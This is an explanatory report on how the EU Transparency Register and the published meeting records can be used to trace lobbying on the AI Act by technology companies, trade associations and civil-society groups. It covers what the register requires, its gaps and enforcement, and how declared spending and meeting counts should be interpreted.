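# The EU Transparency Register as a record of lobbying on the AI Act

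## What the EU Transparency Register is and who must sign up

The EU Transparency Register is a public online database of organisations and self-employed people who lobby the European Union. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, runs it jointly with the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states), which amend and adopt those laws. A citizen can look up a company and see what it lobbies on, whom it hires to help, roughly what it spends and which of its people hold a pass to the Parliament's buildings. Over 17,000 organisations were registered as of 27 April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026).

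Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama AI models, is a good example. Its entry is under the name of an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and has the number 28666427835-74. Searching by number is safer than searching by name. Registrants, the organisations and people with an entry, must give their number whenever they deal with an EU institution. The fields that follow are the same for every company because they come from an annex to the register's rules, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021).

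Meta's entry begins with its addresses, its website, the person legally responsible, the person in charge of EU relations, and the company's goals and fields of interest. Meta also has to estimate its lobbyists in full-time equivalents, rating each person at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a full-time job. It also names the associations it belongs to. This matters because when a company lobbies purely on behalf of a trade association, the activity counts as the association's and belongs in the association's entry.

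Other fields cover links to the EU institutions. Meta names the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, and a reader would look here for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The database adds some details automatically, such as seats on the Commission's expert groups and the names of people with Parliament passes. It also shows meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have declared with the registrant.

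Finally, companies declare their annual lobbying costs as a range (a cost bracket), never as an exact sum. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a campaign group's ranking of the biggest spenders, puts Meta in the top bracket, €10 million or more a year. That bracket has no ceiling, so spending of €10 million and €30 million would look the same. Meta must also name every consultancy or law firm it pays to lobby for it, with a bracket for each. The company supplies nearly all of this information itself. The register's staff check entries, but the registrant is responsible for their accuracy.

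### How the register came about

In 1989, long before the database existed, Alman Metten, a Dutch MEP, suggested a common register for the Commission and Parliament. Three years later Marc Galle, a Belgian MEP, wrote a report calling for a public register that would include lobbyists' budgets. *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a review by legal scholars at the University of Barcelona, attributes the failure of Galle's attempt partly to hostile MEPs and partly to the Commission, which wanted lobbyists to write their own codes of conduct.

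The Commission opened its own voluntary register in 2008 and set up a joint one with Parliament in 2011. The two institutions revised the rules in 2014, when the Council joined as an observer, according to *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by three officials who speak for the register. The Council became a full partner with the agreement of May 2021, which took effect on 1 July that year and still applies. People in the field mostly call it the interinstitutional agreement, shortened here to "the 2021 agreement".

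### Why there is no law behind it

The register has never been backed by a law that puts duties directly on lobbyists and lets an authority fine them. Its legal basis is Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament, Council and Commission agree on how they will cooperate and make that agreement binding. Article 15 of the 2021 agreement binds only "the signatory institutions", and lobbyists did not sign it. A company that lobbies without registering therefore breaks no EU law by doing so.

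In 2014, MEPs urged the Commission to propose legislation for the register, but the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker chose to propose an agreement between the institutions, according to The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns on lobbying rules. Part of the reason is probably that the EU treaties have no article specifically for regulating lobbyists, and the general fallback, Article 352, needs the consent of every government. An agreement needs the consent of only the three institutions, and even that took five years to negotiate. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, MEPs welcomed the 2021 agreement but still asked, in the same text, for talks to continue towards a register backed by binding law.

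When a registrant breaks the code of conduct, the register's staff can remove its entry, bar it from registering again for 20 working days to two years, and publish the fact, but they cannot fine anyone. How much removal hurts depends on what an organisation cannot do without an entry. It could hurt a company that wants to meet commissioners a good deal. A group that works through open letters and commissioned studies would hardly notice, and an organisation that never registered cannot be removed. LobbyControl argues that only a legally binding register could bring meaningful sanctions for false data. That seems right about fines, but a two-year ban would still matter to a company of Meta's size.

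The EU is now drafting a law on lobbying campaigns on behalf of governments outside the EU. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the directive on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026), and talks with Parliament come next. People and organisations doing such work would have to register, and the member state whose officials they target would enforce this duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). The directive would change little for most lobbying on AI, since an American company that lobbies for its own interests is not acting for a foreign government.

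### What counts as lobbying

The 2021 agreement uses the term "interest representation" for lobbying. Under Article 3, any activity counts if its aim is to influence how the EU makes or carries out policy or legislation, or how its institutions take decisions. This includes meetings, conferences, answers to public consultations, communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives, position papers, draft amendments, opinion polls, open letters and research commissioned for that purpose. A think-tank study on the costs of the AI Act counts if its purpose is to influence the law.

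Article 4 then takes a number of activities out again:

- legal and professional advice, when it consists of representing clients in mediation or conciliation, defending their procedural rights, or helping them comply with existing law;
- submissions in a legal or administrative procedure, or under an EU contract or grant;
- the formal "social dialogue" between employers and trade unions;
- answers to direct and specific requests from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise;
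- what individuals do in a strictly personal capacity, such as writing to their MEP;
- spontaneous meetings, and meetings of a purely private or social kind.

Some bodies are exempt whatever they do. These are the public authorities of member states, including their embassies and regional governments; associations that act only for such authorities; intergovernmental organisations; political parties; and churches. The exemption does not cover separate organisations that parties create or offices that churches open to deal with the EU. Non-EU governments are exempt when their own diplomats represent them, but not when they hire a consultancy to do so.

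Several of these exemptions are hard to check from outside. If a Commission official emails an AI company to ask how much computing power it used to train a model, the reply is exempt. If the company adds two pages on why the legal threshold for computing power should be higher, those pages look like lobbying, but they may well be in the same email. A law firm can give a client exempt advice on complying with the AI Act and also draft an amendment to it for that client, which isn't exempt. Spontaneous conversations are exempt too, but only the people involved know whether a conversation at a reception was spontaneous. The exemption for national authorities is probably the biggest in practice, since a ministry can press for lighter AI rules in the Council all year without appearing in the register.

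### Conditionality

Nobody is strictly required to join the Transparency Register, but some lobbying activities are open only to registrants. This principle is called conditionality, and each institution chooses which activities it covers. Commissioners, for instance, may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and Parliament gives access passes only to lobbyists whose organisation has an entry. The official title of the 2021 agreement includes the word "mandatory", and *Lobbying in the EU* accordingly describes a move from a voluntary system to a compulsory one. Navarro and colleagues more precisely describe registration as voluntary but mandatory for key lobbying activities.

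The French company Mistral AI is an example of how this affects firms that want access to the Commission. Pouré's request to the Commission for documents, *meetings with mistral ai*, lists three meetings the company had in 2025: with Commissioner Stéphane Séjourné on 21 March, with Michael McGrath on 10 October and with Ekaterina Zaharieva on 16 October. No law obliged Mistral AI to join the register, but if the Commission followed its own rule, the company had to be registered on each of those days to get the meetings.

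Campaigners for stricter rules were disappointed with this arrangement from the start. ALTER-EU, a coalition of groups that work on lobbying transparency, objected that the register still relies on incentives and that the 2021 agreement does not even list them, because the institutions could not agree on a common set and left each one to draft its own. Margarida Silva of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made much the same complaint in The Parliament Magazine's *EU institutions reach agreement on new interinstitutional transparency register*. She said the reform was meant to make the register compulsory in practice by widening the "no registration, no meeting" rule, but the institutions failed to find a common position. Silva had not yet seen the final text, but it supports her on this point, since Article 5 commits the three institutions to conditionality as a principle and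 leaves the measures to each of them.

### What the three classes of registrant disclose

Applicants fill in one of three forms. All applicants must declare any EU grants that help pay their running costs, but the other financial information they must disclose differs greatly between forms.

Companies, trade associations and others who promote their own interests, or those of their members, declare their annual spending on EU lobbying in brackets. The brackets are fairly narrow at the lower end (€10,000 to €24,999, for example), €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, and as much as €1 million wide near the top. The figure covers the registrant's last closed financial year, so it is always somewhat old. These registrants also name each intermediary they pay and declare a separate bracket for each. ALTER-EU, though disappointed, welcomed the smaller brackets and the duty to disclose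 every hired firm and its cost.

Intermediaries are consultancies and law firms that lobby for others. They declare their revenue from each client and the laws and policies the client pays them to work on. Revenue is declared in brackets, the highest being €1 million or more per client, and the database adds up the total. Both client and intermediary must have entries, so the same contract should appear as a cost in one and as income in the other, and readers can compare the two.

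Bodies that do not represent commercial interests, such as charities, campaign groups, foundations and universities, do not declare lobbying costs. They give their total budget and main types of funding, and must name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget. A campaign group's €3 million budget pays for everything it does, including work unrelated to Brussels, while a company's €3 million is an estimate of its EU lobbying alone, so comparing the two figures makes the group's lobbying look far bigger than it is. The 10 per cent threshold also means that a think tank that gets 9 per cent of its budget from each of five technology companies, nearly half in total, doesn't have to name any of them as contributors.

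### Who runs it

Two bodies run the register. One is the Management Board, made up of the secretaries-general of Parliament, Council and Commission, their most senior civil servants, who meet at least once a year. They set priorities and the budget, adopt the annual report and hear objections from penalised registrants. A registrant who disagrees with the board's decision can go to the EU's Court of Justice or complain to the European Ombudsman. The chair rotates every year, and the Council holds it in 2026, according to the Transparency Register's *Structure* page.

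The Secretariat, made up of the heads of the three institutions' transparency units and their staff, does the daily work. It decides whether applicants are eligible, helps them with their entries, checks the data and handles complaints. Both bodies decide by consensus, so any one of the three institutions can block a decision. Neither has an outside member, so the officials who oversee lobbyists all work for the institutions being lobbied.

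The Management Board's annual report has a chapter of facts about the register and its content, and the 2025 edition came out on 25 August 2026, according to the Transparency Register's *Documents* page. Counts of registered organisations from other sources can't be compared directly with counts of lobbyists, because one organisation can employ many. *Lobbying in the EU* compares a figure of over 12,800 organisations with an estimate of nearly 30,000 lobbyists in Brussels, and concludes that the register falls far short of reality. The gap between those numbers is weak evidence of how many stay off the register.

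### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. It bans a few, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about ten weeks before the 2021 agreement took effect. Existing registrants then had six months to update their entries to meet the new rules, so the earliest lobbying on the Act fell under the older, looser disclosure rules. Parliament and the Council reached a political deal in December 2023, in closed negotiations with the Commission known as trilogues, and the law entered into force in August 2024. In July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow to show that they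 comply with their duties under the Act. Those duties began to apply the next month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, data protection law and other digital rules. The Commission describes the package as simplification, but LobbyControl says it threatens to weaken the Act severely. Among other things, it would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, most of which the 2024 text had set for August 2026. The dates now in force are in the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, and the 2024 version is no longer a reliable source for them.

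## Finding who lobbied on the AI Act and what they spent

There is no official list of the organisations that lobbied on the AI Act, so an investigator has to build one from the register. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Search the entries for the Act. Registrants describe the laws they target in their own words, so it helps to try several terms: "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", the procedure number 2021/0106(COD) and, for recent lobbying, "Code of Practice" and "Digital Omnibus".
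2. Sort the results by type, because companies, consultancies and charities declare different kinds of money.
3. Read each company's cost bracket and note which financial year it covers.
4. Add up the lower ends of the brackets, leaving out consultancies whose clients are already on the list.
5. Check the largest and oddest figures against staff numbers, Parliament passes and older entries.

A word search alone will miss any company that wrote only "digital policy", while the register's filter for fields of interest returns too many organisations. For *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) filtered for companies interested in "Digital economy and society" and got 1,277 organisations. They removed most banks, holding companies, publishers and broadcasters, then added firms from a Forbes list and from trade associations' membership lists, ending with 612 companies and associations.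 For the AI Act, it probably makes sense to use the filter to build a long list and the word search to find the organisations that name the Act.

### LobbyFacts and why old entries matter

The official register has no archive of past entries for readers to search, but LobbyFacts.eu, a free database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, has copied the register daily since February 2012, according to its *Disclaimer*. LobbyFacts also matches registrants with their published meetings with senior Commission officials. Transparency International EU's Integrity Watch EU covers current entries and, according to Kergueno, updates every day.

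Meta's current register entry no longer shows what it spent in 2023, the year of the trilogues on the AI Act. Meta could declare that figure only once its 2023 accounts had closed, and it has since replaced it with newer ones. A company may also drop the AI Act from its list of targeted laws once it has moved on to the Digital Omnibus. Old entries also show sudden changes. The food company Danone used to declare €400,000 to €499,999 a year, but in February 2026 its figure dropped to between €50,000 and €99,999. LobbyControl wants the Secretariat to investigate the drop.

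LobbyFacts shows no register data between 20 September 2021 and 12 May 2022, because the daily files lacked some registrants' financial data while registrants were moving to the new format. The gap covers early months of Parliament's and the Council's work on the AI Act. The database also contains several hundred duplicates, where an organisation registered again under a new number, so a company's history may be split between two records. LobbyFacts advises users to confirm its data at the official sources, which is easy for a current entry but much harder for one from 2019.

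### Who the registrants are

The biggest technology companies are the easiest to find. LobbyControl found that in May 2026 Meta declared at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million, Microsoft €7 million and the chip maker Qualcomm €4.5 million. AI is only one of many subjects these companies lobby on. For OpenAI or Mistral AI it is nearly the whole business, so their declared spending brackets should be a closer guide to what they spend lobbying on AI rules. Rojas (2026), in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, reports that Mistral recently presented a 22-point plan for AI in Brussels, but the cost of promoting it would appear in the register only after the company closes its 2026 accounts.

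Companies also lobby through trade associations. DigitalEurope, whose members include all five Big Tech companies as well as Airbus and Bayer, declared €1.25 million in 2021. DOT Europe declared €500,000 and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) €400,000. These figures, from Bank and colleagues, are old and mainly useful as a baseline. DigitalEurope has since become one of the sector's ten biggest spenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

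Companies also lobby through consultancies, which are worth searching for separately. In 2019 and 2020 Google paid 12 of them about €1.28 million, almost a quarter of its lobbying budget, and Qualcomm spent nearly three quarters of its budget this way. Two firms, Afore Consulting and Flint Europe, each worked for four of the five Big Tech companies. If the AI Act is the only law a consultancy's entry lists for a client, the bracket for that client shows roughly what it paid for AI lobbying alone, which a company's own entry can't show.

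Some groups that speak for small firms get money from large ones. Allied for Startups had funding from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple when Bank and colleagues looked at it, and SME Connect had Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber among its members. Think tanks are harder to classify. LobbyControl describes the Center for Data Innovation as funded by Big Tech. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told the Dutch research group SOMO that equating funding with a lack of independence is "reductive" (*Innovation or irrelevance*). A reader who finds the same argument in a company's letter and a think tank's study should know who paid for both, though funding doesn't prove that the company dictated the study.

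Open-source AI firms, such as Hugging Face, fill in the same form as other companies. Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts open-source code, so GitHub's lobbying may be in Microsoft's entry. Rightsholders (publishers, record companies and others who own the works that AI models are trained on) mostly lobby through associations, such as the newspaper publishers' ENPA and the magazine publishers' EMMA. Bank and colleagues left publishers and broadcasters out of their count of the digital industry, so the count largely misses these companies' lobbying on AI and copyright.

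The last group is civil-society organisations, including the consumer organisation BEUC, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The entry for CEFIC, a chemical-industry association, shows how far a total budget can overstate lobbying. CEFIC declares €12.29 million in lobbying costs out of a total budget of €47.3 million, so its figure would be nearly four times as large if it declared only its budget, as non-commercial registrants do. For non-commercial organisations that were already registered before September 2021, LobbyFacts still has the lobbying costs they declared under the old rules, which can be compared with companies' costs.

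### What the tallies count

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's declared spending three times.

| Tally | Declared spending per year | Companies and associations | Full-time-equivalent lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | €97 million | 612 | not comparable |
| September 2023 | €113 million | 651 | 699 |
| October 2025 | €151 million | 733 | 890 |

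The first row comes from Bank and colleagues. They also counted 1,452 lobbyists, but these are apparently individual people, so the number doesn't belong in the last column. The second row's figures for spending and registrants come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). For 2025, TechCentral.ie (2025) gives the number of registrants and The Brussels Times compares the numbers of lobbyists.

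The two groups count each company's spending at the lower end of its declared bracket, so €400,000 to €499,999 counts as €400,000. The only exception is the lowest bracket, under €10,000, which they count as €5,000. This makes the totals conservative, provided companies report honestly. However, a rise in one company's spending from €399,000 to €401,000 adds €100,000 to the total, while a rise from €401,000 to €499,000 adds nothing. Such distortions should mostly cancel out across hundreds of companies, but they can mislead anyone who follows a single company from year to year.

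The table also includes organisations whose spending is not in the total. In 2021 the 612 organisations included 69 companies that mainly work in other sectors, whose spending Bank and colleagues left out, 84 organisations that had no entry in the register, and 18 that had entries but no spending figure.

In June 2026 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published a much lower figure for tech, €73 million. The figure is lower because the new study covers only registrants that declare €1 million or more. Tech had 23 of these, compared with 733 organisations in the 2025 tally, and they declared 57.8 per cent more than in 2020. The study also leaves out consultancies and law firms, to avoid double counting, and 16 entries across all sectors whose spending looked implausibly high. The two totals come from different dates, but together they suggest that around two dozen organisations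 account for about half of the industry's declared spending.

### How much of the growth is real

The 2025 total was 33.6 per cent higher than the one for 2023, and Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) leads with that increase. Part of it comes from there being more registrants. Their number rose from 651 to 733, or 12.6 per cent. Average declared spending rose from about €174,000 (€113 million divided by 651) to about €206,000 (€151 million divided by 733), or 18.7 per cent. Multiplied together, the two changes give the total:

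1.126 × 1.187 ≈ 1.336

The 82 additional registrants probably spent less than the average, since three quarters of the companies declared less than €200,000 in 2021. If the newcomers declared €50,000 each, they added €4.1 million of the €38 million increase. At €200,000 each, they added €16.4 million, which is still less than half. So most of the growth probably came from organisations that were already registered. The 2023 analysis found a similar pattern for the two years before, with growth concentrated in the top quarter of companies.

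Inflation explains another part of the increase. Declared costs are usually about a year old, so the comparison is roughly between 2022 and 2024, and EU consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent between those years. Adjusting for this cuts the growth in average spending from 18.7 per cent to about 9 per cent. The number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists, which inflation doesn't affect, rose by 27 per cent, from 699 to 890, or by about 13 per cent per registrant. Declared spending per lobbyist rose by only 5 per cent, less than inflation, so the industry seems to have spent most of the extra money on more lobbyists.

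Money is counted twice if a company includes its DigitalEurope membership fee in its lobbying costs and DigitalEurope then spends the fee on lobbying and declares it too. But the ten biggest digital associations together declared only about €3.5 million in 2021, less than 4 per cent of the €97 million total, so the effect would be slight even if all of it came from fees that members had also declared. The effect may be larger now that DigitalEurope is among the top spenders. Double counting affects the growth rate only if the associations' share of the total changes.

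Declared costs include all of a company's EU lobbying, which is a much bigger difficulty for anyone studying the AI Act. Amazon's €9 million covers lobbying on competition, online marketplaces and everything else it discusses with the institutions, and the register doesn't break the sum down by law. The €151 million is therefore a ceiling on what these registrants declared for AI lobbying, and the real amount could be a small fraction of it. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, links the increase to growing pressure from the US administration over the EU's rules on online platforms and AI. The timing fits, but the figures don't show how much was spent on either.

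### How reliable the entries are

Parliament passes and Commission meetings are among the few details that registrants don't supply themselves, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides for journalists, so they are the best check on the rest. An organisation that has several passes and dozens of meetings but declares almost no costs has probably understated its spending, and one that declares €2 million but has no passes or meetings has probably overstated it.

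In 2024 the Secretariat checked 3,536 applications and 4,441 existing entries. BEUC's *The Transparency Register* counts more than 12,400 registrants that year, so most existing entries went unchecked. The EU's Court of Auditors has also criticised this weakness. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) listed hundreds of entries with implausible data.

Complaints seem to work better than routine checks, at least for the entries that campaigners choose to challenge. In February 2025 the two groups challenged 28 entries. The Secretariat got 17 registrants to correct their figures, removed seven from the register and accepted that four had been right, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. None of the registrants paid a penalty. Nestlé had under-declared its spending by €850,000 and the software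 company Oracle by roughly €100,000.

Campaigners tend to stress under-reporting, and LobbyControl believes its own total for the biggest spenders is too low for that reason. However, the corrections mostly reduced the total. They added €2.45 million to entries and took away €45.3 million, about half by reducing figures and half by removing entries. Raw totals from the register can therefore be too high as well as too low, so step 5 above is worth doing. The corrections don't show that over-reporting is more common, because a small association with a budget of millions is easy to spot, while a company that leaves out half its costs may look normal.

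Allied for Startups is the case closest to AI lobbying. Its 2020 entry, preserved in LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, lists costs of €100,000 to €199,999 and the equivalent of three full-time lobbyists. That is between €33,000 and €67,000 per lobbyist, assuming the group spent nothing on an office or events. LobbyControl (2025) said that the group had under-reported its budget for years and that the register had forced it to correct its entry after a complaint by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory.

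Amazon also raised its declared budget, to at least €4.5 million in the spring of 2024 and further after that. The Secretariat had notified it of a complaint in December 2023 and then questioned it about its consultancies and think tanks, Euronews (2024) reports. The Secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its relationship with two think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Centre for European Reform. Corrections like these make growth figures harder to interpret, because when a company starts declaring costs it used to leave out, its spending appears to jump even if its lobbying hasn't changed. They may explain some of Amazon's rise from €2.75 million in the 2021 tally to €9 million in 2026, and a little of the industry's 33.6 per cent increase.

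In February 2024 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies, found maladministration in how the Secretariat had handled complaints about two registrants with alleged links to the food industry. The Ombudsman said the Secretariat had done little more than assess the two organisations' own replies, and had read the word "affiliation" too narrowly for the purpose of the register. Such a narrow reading would also let start-up groups and think tanks with Big Tech money leave out the links that readers most need to see. One of the two organisations had already left the register, so the Ombudsman made four suggestions instead of asking for a new investigation. In summary, the Ombudsman called for more thorough and meaningful investigations (European Ombudsman, *Ombudsman calls on EU Transparency Register Secretariat to improve*, 2024).

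The Secretariat replied to the European Ombudsman that it now explains to complainants which parts of a complaint it can accept, and that it gives registrants clear instructions on what to fix when it doubts their information. It also pointed to its priorities for 2025, which include better communication about complaints. Better communication would help complainants, but it wouldn't address the Ombudsman's main criticism that the Secretariat had relied on the word of the organisations it was investigating.

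A more recent case shows that the Secretariat can act firmly, if slowly. By May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory had complained that MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to Viktor Orbán, didn't disclose its finances. The Secretariat suspended it from the register in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. MCC Brussels denies wrongdoing.

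## Counting the meetings, and what the meeting rules miss

Published meetings are better evidence of lobbying on the AI Act than declared spending, because a company's declared spending covers everything it lobbies on, while a published meeting has a date and usually a subject. But after the Commission proposed the Act, Parliament widened its duty to publish meetings in November 2023, and the Commission widened its own in January 2025. A count from 2025 will therefore be higher than one from 2022 even if lobbyists met the same number of people.

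### Who must publish

Under the Commission's 2014 rules, commissioners, their cabinets (personal staff) and the directors-general who head its departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Good Lobby puts this group at around 400 people. Two decisions replaced these rules from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers commissioners and cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extends the duty to all managers down to heads of unit, who may now meet only registrants. Kergueno puts the number of officials covered at over 1,400.

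Within two weeks they must publish the date, place and subject of each meeting and the names of the official and the organisation, but they don't have to name the individual lobbyists. They must also publish minutes with the main points and positions, a new requirement. The minutes can contain very little detail. The Good Lobby, citing the investigative outlet Follow the Money, describes some minutes that mention only "current affairs" and one set that is 25 words long.

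The 2024 decisions also removed the word "bilateral" from the definition of a meeting, which had been a "bilateral encounter", so a meeting with several companies at once now clearly counts. Staff below head of unit, including many who draft texts, can still meet unregistered lobbyists and don't have to publish anything.

For most of the time MEPs worked on the Act, only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the MEPs who steer a bill) and shadow rapporteurs (their counterparts from other political groups) had to publish their scheduled meetings. Since 1 November 2023, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish theirs. Parliament still advises them to meet only registrants but doesn't require it, and they don't have to publish minutes. According to Navarro and colleagues, managers on Parliament's staff, from heads of unit up, have been allowed to meet only registrants since May 2025.

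The Council's rules are the weakest. The secretary-general and directors-general of its secretariat may meet only registrants, but they don't have to publish the meetings, and they have no vote on laws. The member states, which do vote, promised in 2021 that their ambassadors to the EU and the ambassadors' deputies would meet only registrants and publish the meetings, but only during their country's six-month Council presidency and the six months before it. France held the presidency in the first half of 2022, so the promise applied to its ambassador from July 2021 to June 2022. It no longer applied in 2023, when the French government argued that the planned duties for the models behind chatbots were too strict. The promise never covered ministries in the national capitals.

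| Stage of the AI Act | Commission: who publishes | Parliament: who must publish | National ambassadors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to October 2023: proposal, Parliament's position, most of the trilogues | Commissioners, cabinets, directors-general | Chairs, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs | Current and next presidency only |
| November 2023 to December 2024: end of the trilogues, adoption | The same | All MEPs and assistants | The same |
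| Since January 2025: Code of Practice published, Digital Omnibus | All managers down to head of unit, with minutes | All MEPs and assistants | The same |

Meeting counts are safest to compare when the same publication rules applied. An NGO analysis republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that Meta met a far-right MEP once in the last parliamentary term and 38 times so far in this one. Meta may well have changed its strategy, but for most of the last term ordinary far-right MEPs did not have to publish such meetings.

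### How to count

The Commission publishes records of its meetings as a downloadable dataset on the EU's open data portal. Parliament has had a central search for MEPs' meetings since January 2024, and it lists the meetings linked to a particular law under that law's procedure file. Parltrack has older data.

The next step is to search the subject lines. For its study of the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting if its title or related-file field mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. The search has to match whole words, since the letters "ai" also appear in "maintenance" and "fair", and it needs to include the French "IA" and the German "KI". For 2025 onwards it should also include "Code of Practice" and "omnibus". The data don't show whether meetings with subjects such as "digital policy" covered AI. It's probably best to count these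 separately and give a range, with the lower end including only the clear AI meetings.

Matching names is harder in Parliament than at the Commission. According to Kergueno, only slightly more than half of MEPs log an organisation under the official name it has in the register. Kergueno's own employer appears under its full name, as "Transparency EU" and as "TI Europe". A count of meetings by company therefore requires a list of each company's name variants and subsidiaries, all tied to one register number.

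Adding up each company's meetings can count joint meetings more than once. In the first half of 2025, Amazon had 43 meetings with high-level Commission staff, Microsoft 36, Google 35, Apple 29 and Meta 27, according to the campaign groups' report quoted by 9to5Mac. These figures add up to 170, but the report gives a total of 146, which suggests that some meetings included two or more of the companies and that the groups counted each of those meetings once. Double counting may also occur when two MEPs each log the same meeting.

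Transparency International EU's Integrity Watch EU saves much of this work. It brings together Commission meetings, MEPs' meetings and register entries, and its newest section, launched in May 2026, lets users look up lobbyists. By 27 April 2026 it had recorded 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024, more than in the entire previous five-year mandate. It had also recorded 63,518 meetings in Parliament since June 2024, almost as many as in the entire previous term. Kergueno attributes both increases largely to the new rules. Digital economy is among the five fields of interest that registrants cite most, but Kergueno gives no separate total for AI, so users still have to search the meeting subjects themselves.

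### The main counts

The most quoted figures on AI Act lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and 185 of them (67 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019 to 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13 per cent to about 10. The group's press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, rounds the business share down to 66 per cent.

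Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. The other 52 are from the trilogue period, but the data end on 12 October, two months before the final deal. The figures are often wrongly described as figures for the trilogues. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the rapporteurs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI had four meetings that month and seven in the year.

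The comparison with 2019 to 2022 is fairer than most, because the same publication rule applied in both periods. The totals for both periods are surely too low, because vague subject lines hide some meetings and most MEPs could choose whether to publish. The 277 meetings were only 2 per cent of the 12,924 that MEPs published in 2023. If MEPs who distrust industry were more likely to publish, the true business share was higher than 67 per cent.

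The balance was more lopsided at the Commission. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their cabinets. The meetings peaked in June and July, as the trilogues began.

For the first half of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 146 Big Tech meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs. They said this came to three a day, as MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high in first half* (2025) reports. Their own average for the Commission, 1.17 per working day, implies about 125 working days, so the claim holds:

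(146 + 232) ÷ 125 ≈ 3.0

The average would be 2.1 meetings per calendar day. The total covers five companies and every subject they raised. AI was the most lobbied topic, but it was not necessarily the subject of most meetings.

The *Financial Times* published a longer count in October 2026, combining the register with both institutions' meeting data since the June 2024 election. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the newspaper counted 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company. Only 22 of Google's meetings (about 7 per cent) were about the Digital Omnibus. The newspaper calls its figures estimates because it found errors and gaps in the records and had to check part of them by hand.

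It also found about 29,000 MEP meetings with organisations that were not in the register. Some of these organisations are probably public authorities, which are exempt, and others may be registered under a name the search missed. An investigator who looks only at registrants will still miss many meetings with MEPs.

Comparing Google's 302 meetings in just over two years with the 381 since 2014 that Euronews reported in February 2025 may exaggerate the increase. The older figure apparently leaves out MEPs, and almost all of it falls under the narrower Commission rule. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* covers only meetings with MEPs from July 2024 on, and reports 458 between the five Big Tech companies and 206 MEPs.

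### What would a fair share be?

Business had a far larger share of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023 than it has of the register. Companies and trade associations make up 47 per cent of registrants but had 87 per cent of those meetings. NGOs make up 27 per cent of registrants, and civil society had 12 per cent of the meetings. NGOs' share of all Commission meetings since December 2024 is only a little higher, at 16 per cent.

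The register is a poor guide to how meetings should be divided between companies and NGOs, however. The AI Act puts most of its duties on companies that build or use AI, and officials need to hear from them whether a duty is workable, so an even split would be odd. But the Act also exists to protect people such as job applicants screened by software. Most of them will never hire a lobbyist, so the number of NGOs in Brussels is not a good measure of how many people have a stake.

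The number of meetings also depends on who asks for them. Suppose a commissioner's cabinet holds 45 meetings with companies and five with NGOs. It may have had 90 requests from companies and 10 from NGOs and accepted half of each, treating both groups alike. Or it may have had 50 requests from each and accepted 90 per cent of the companies' and 10 per cent of the NGOs'. The published data would look the same, because officials don't have to say who asked for a meeting and refused requests don't appear. An access-to-documents request for the refusals would be a better test of bias than another count of meetings.

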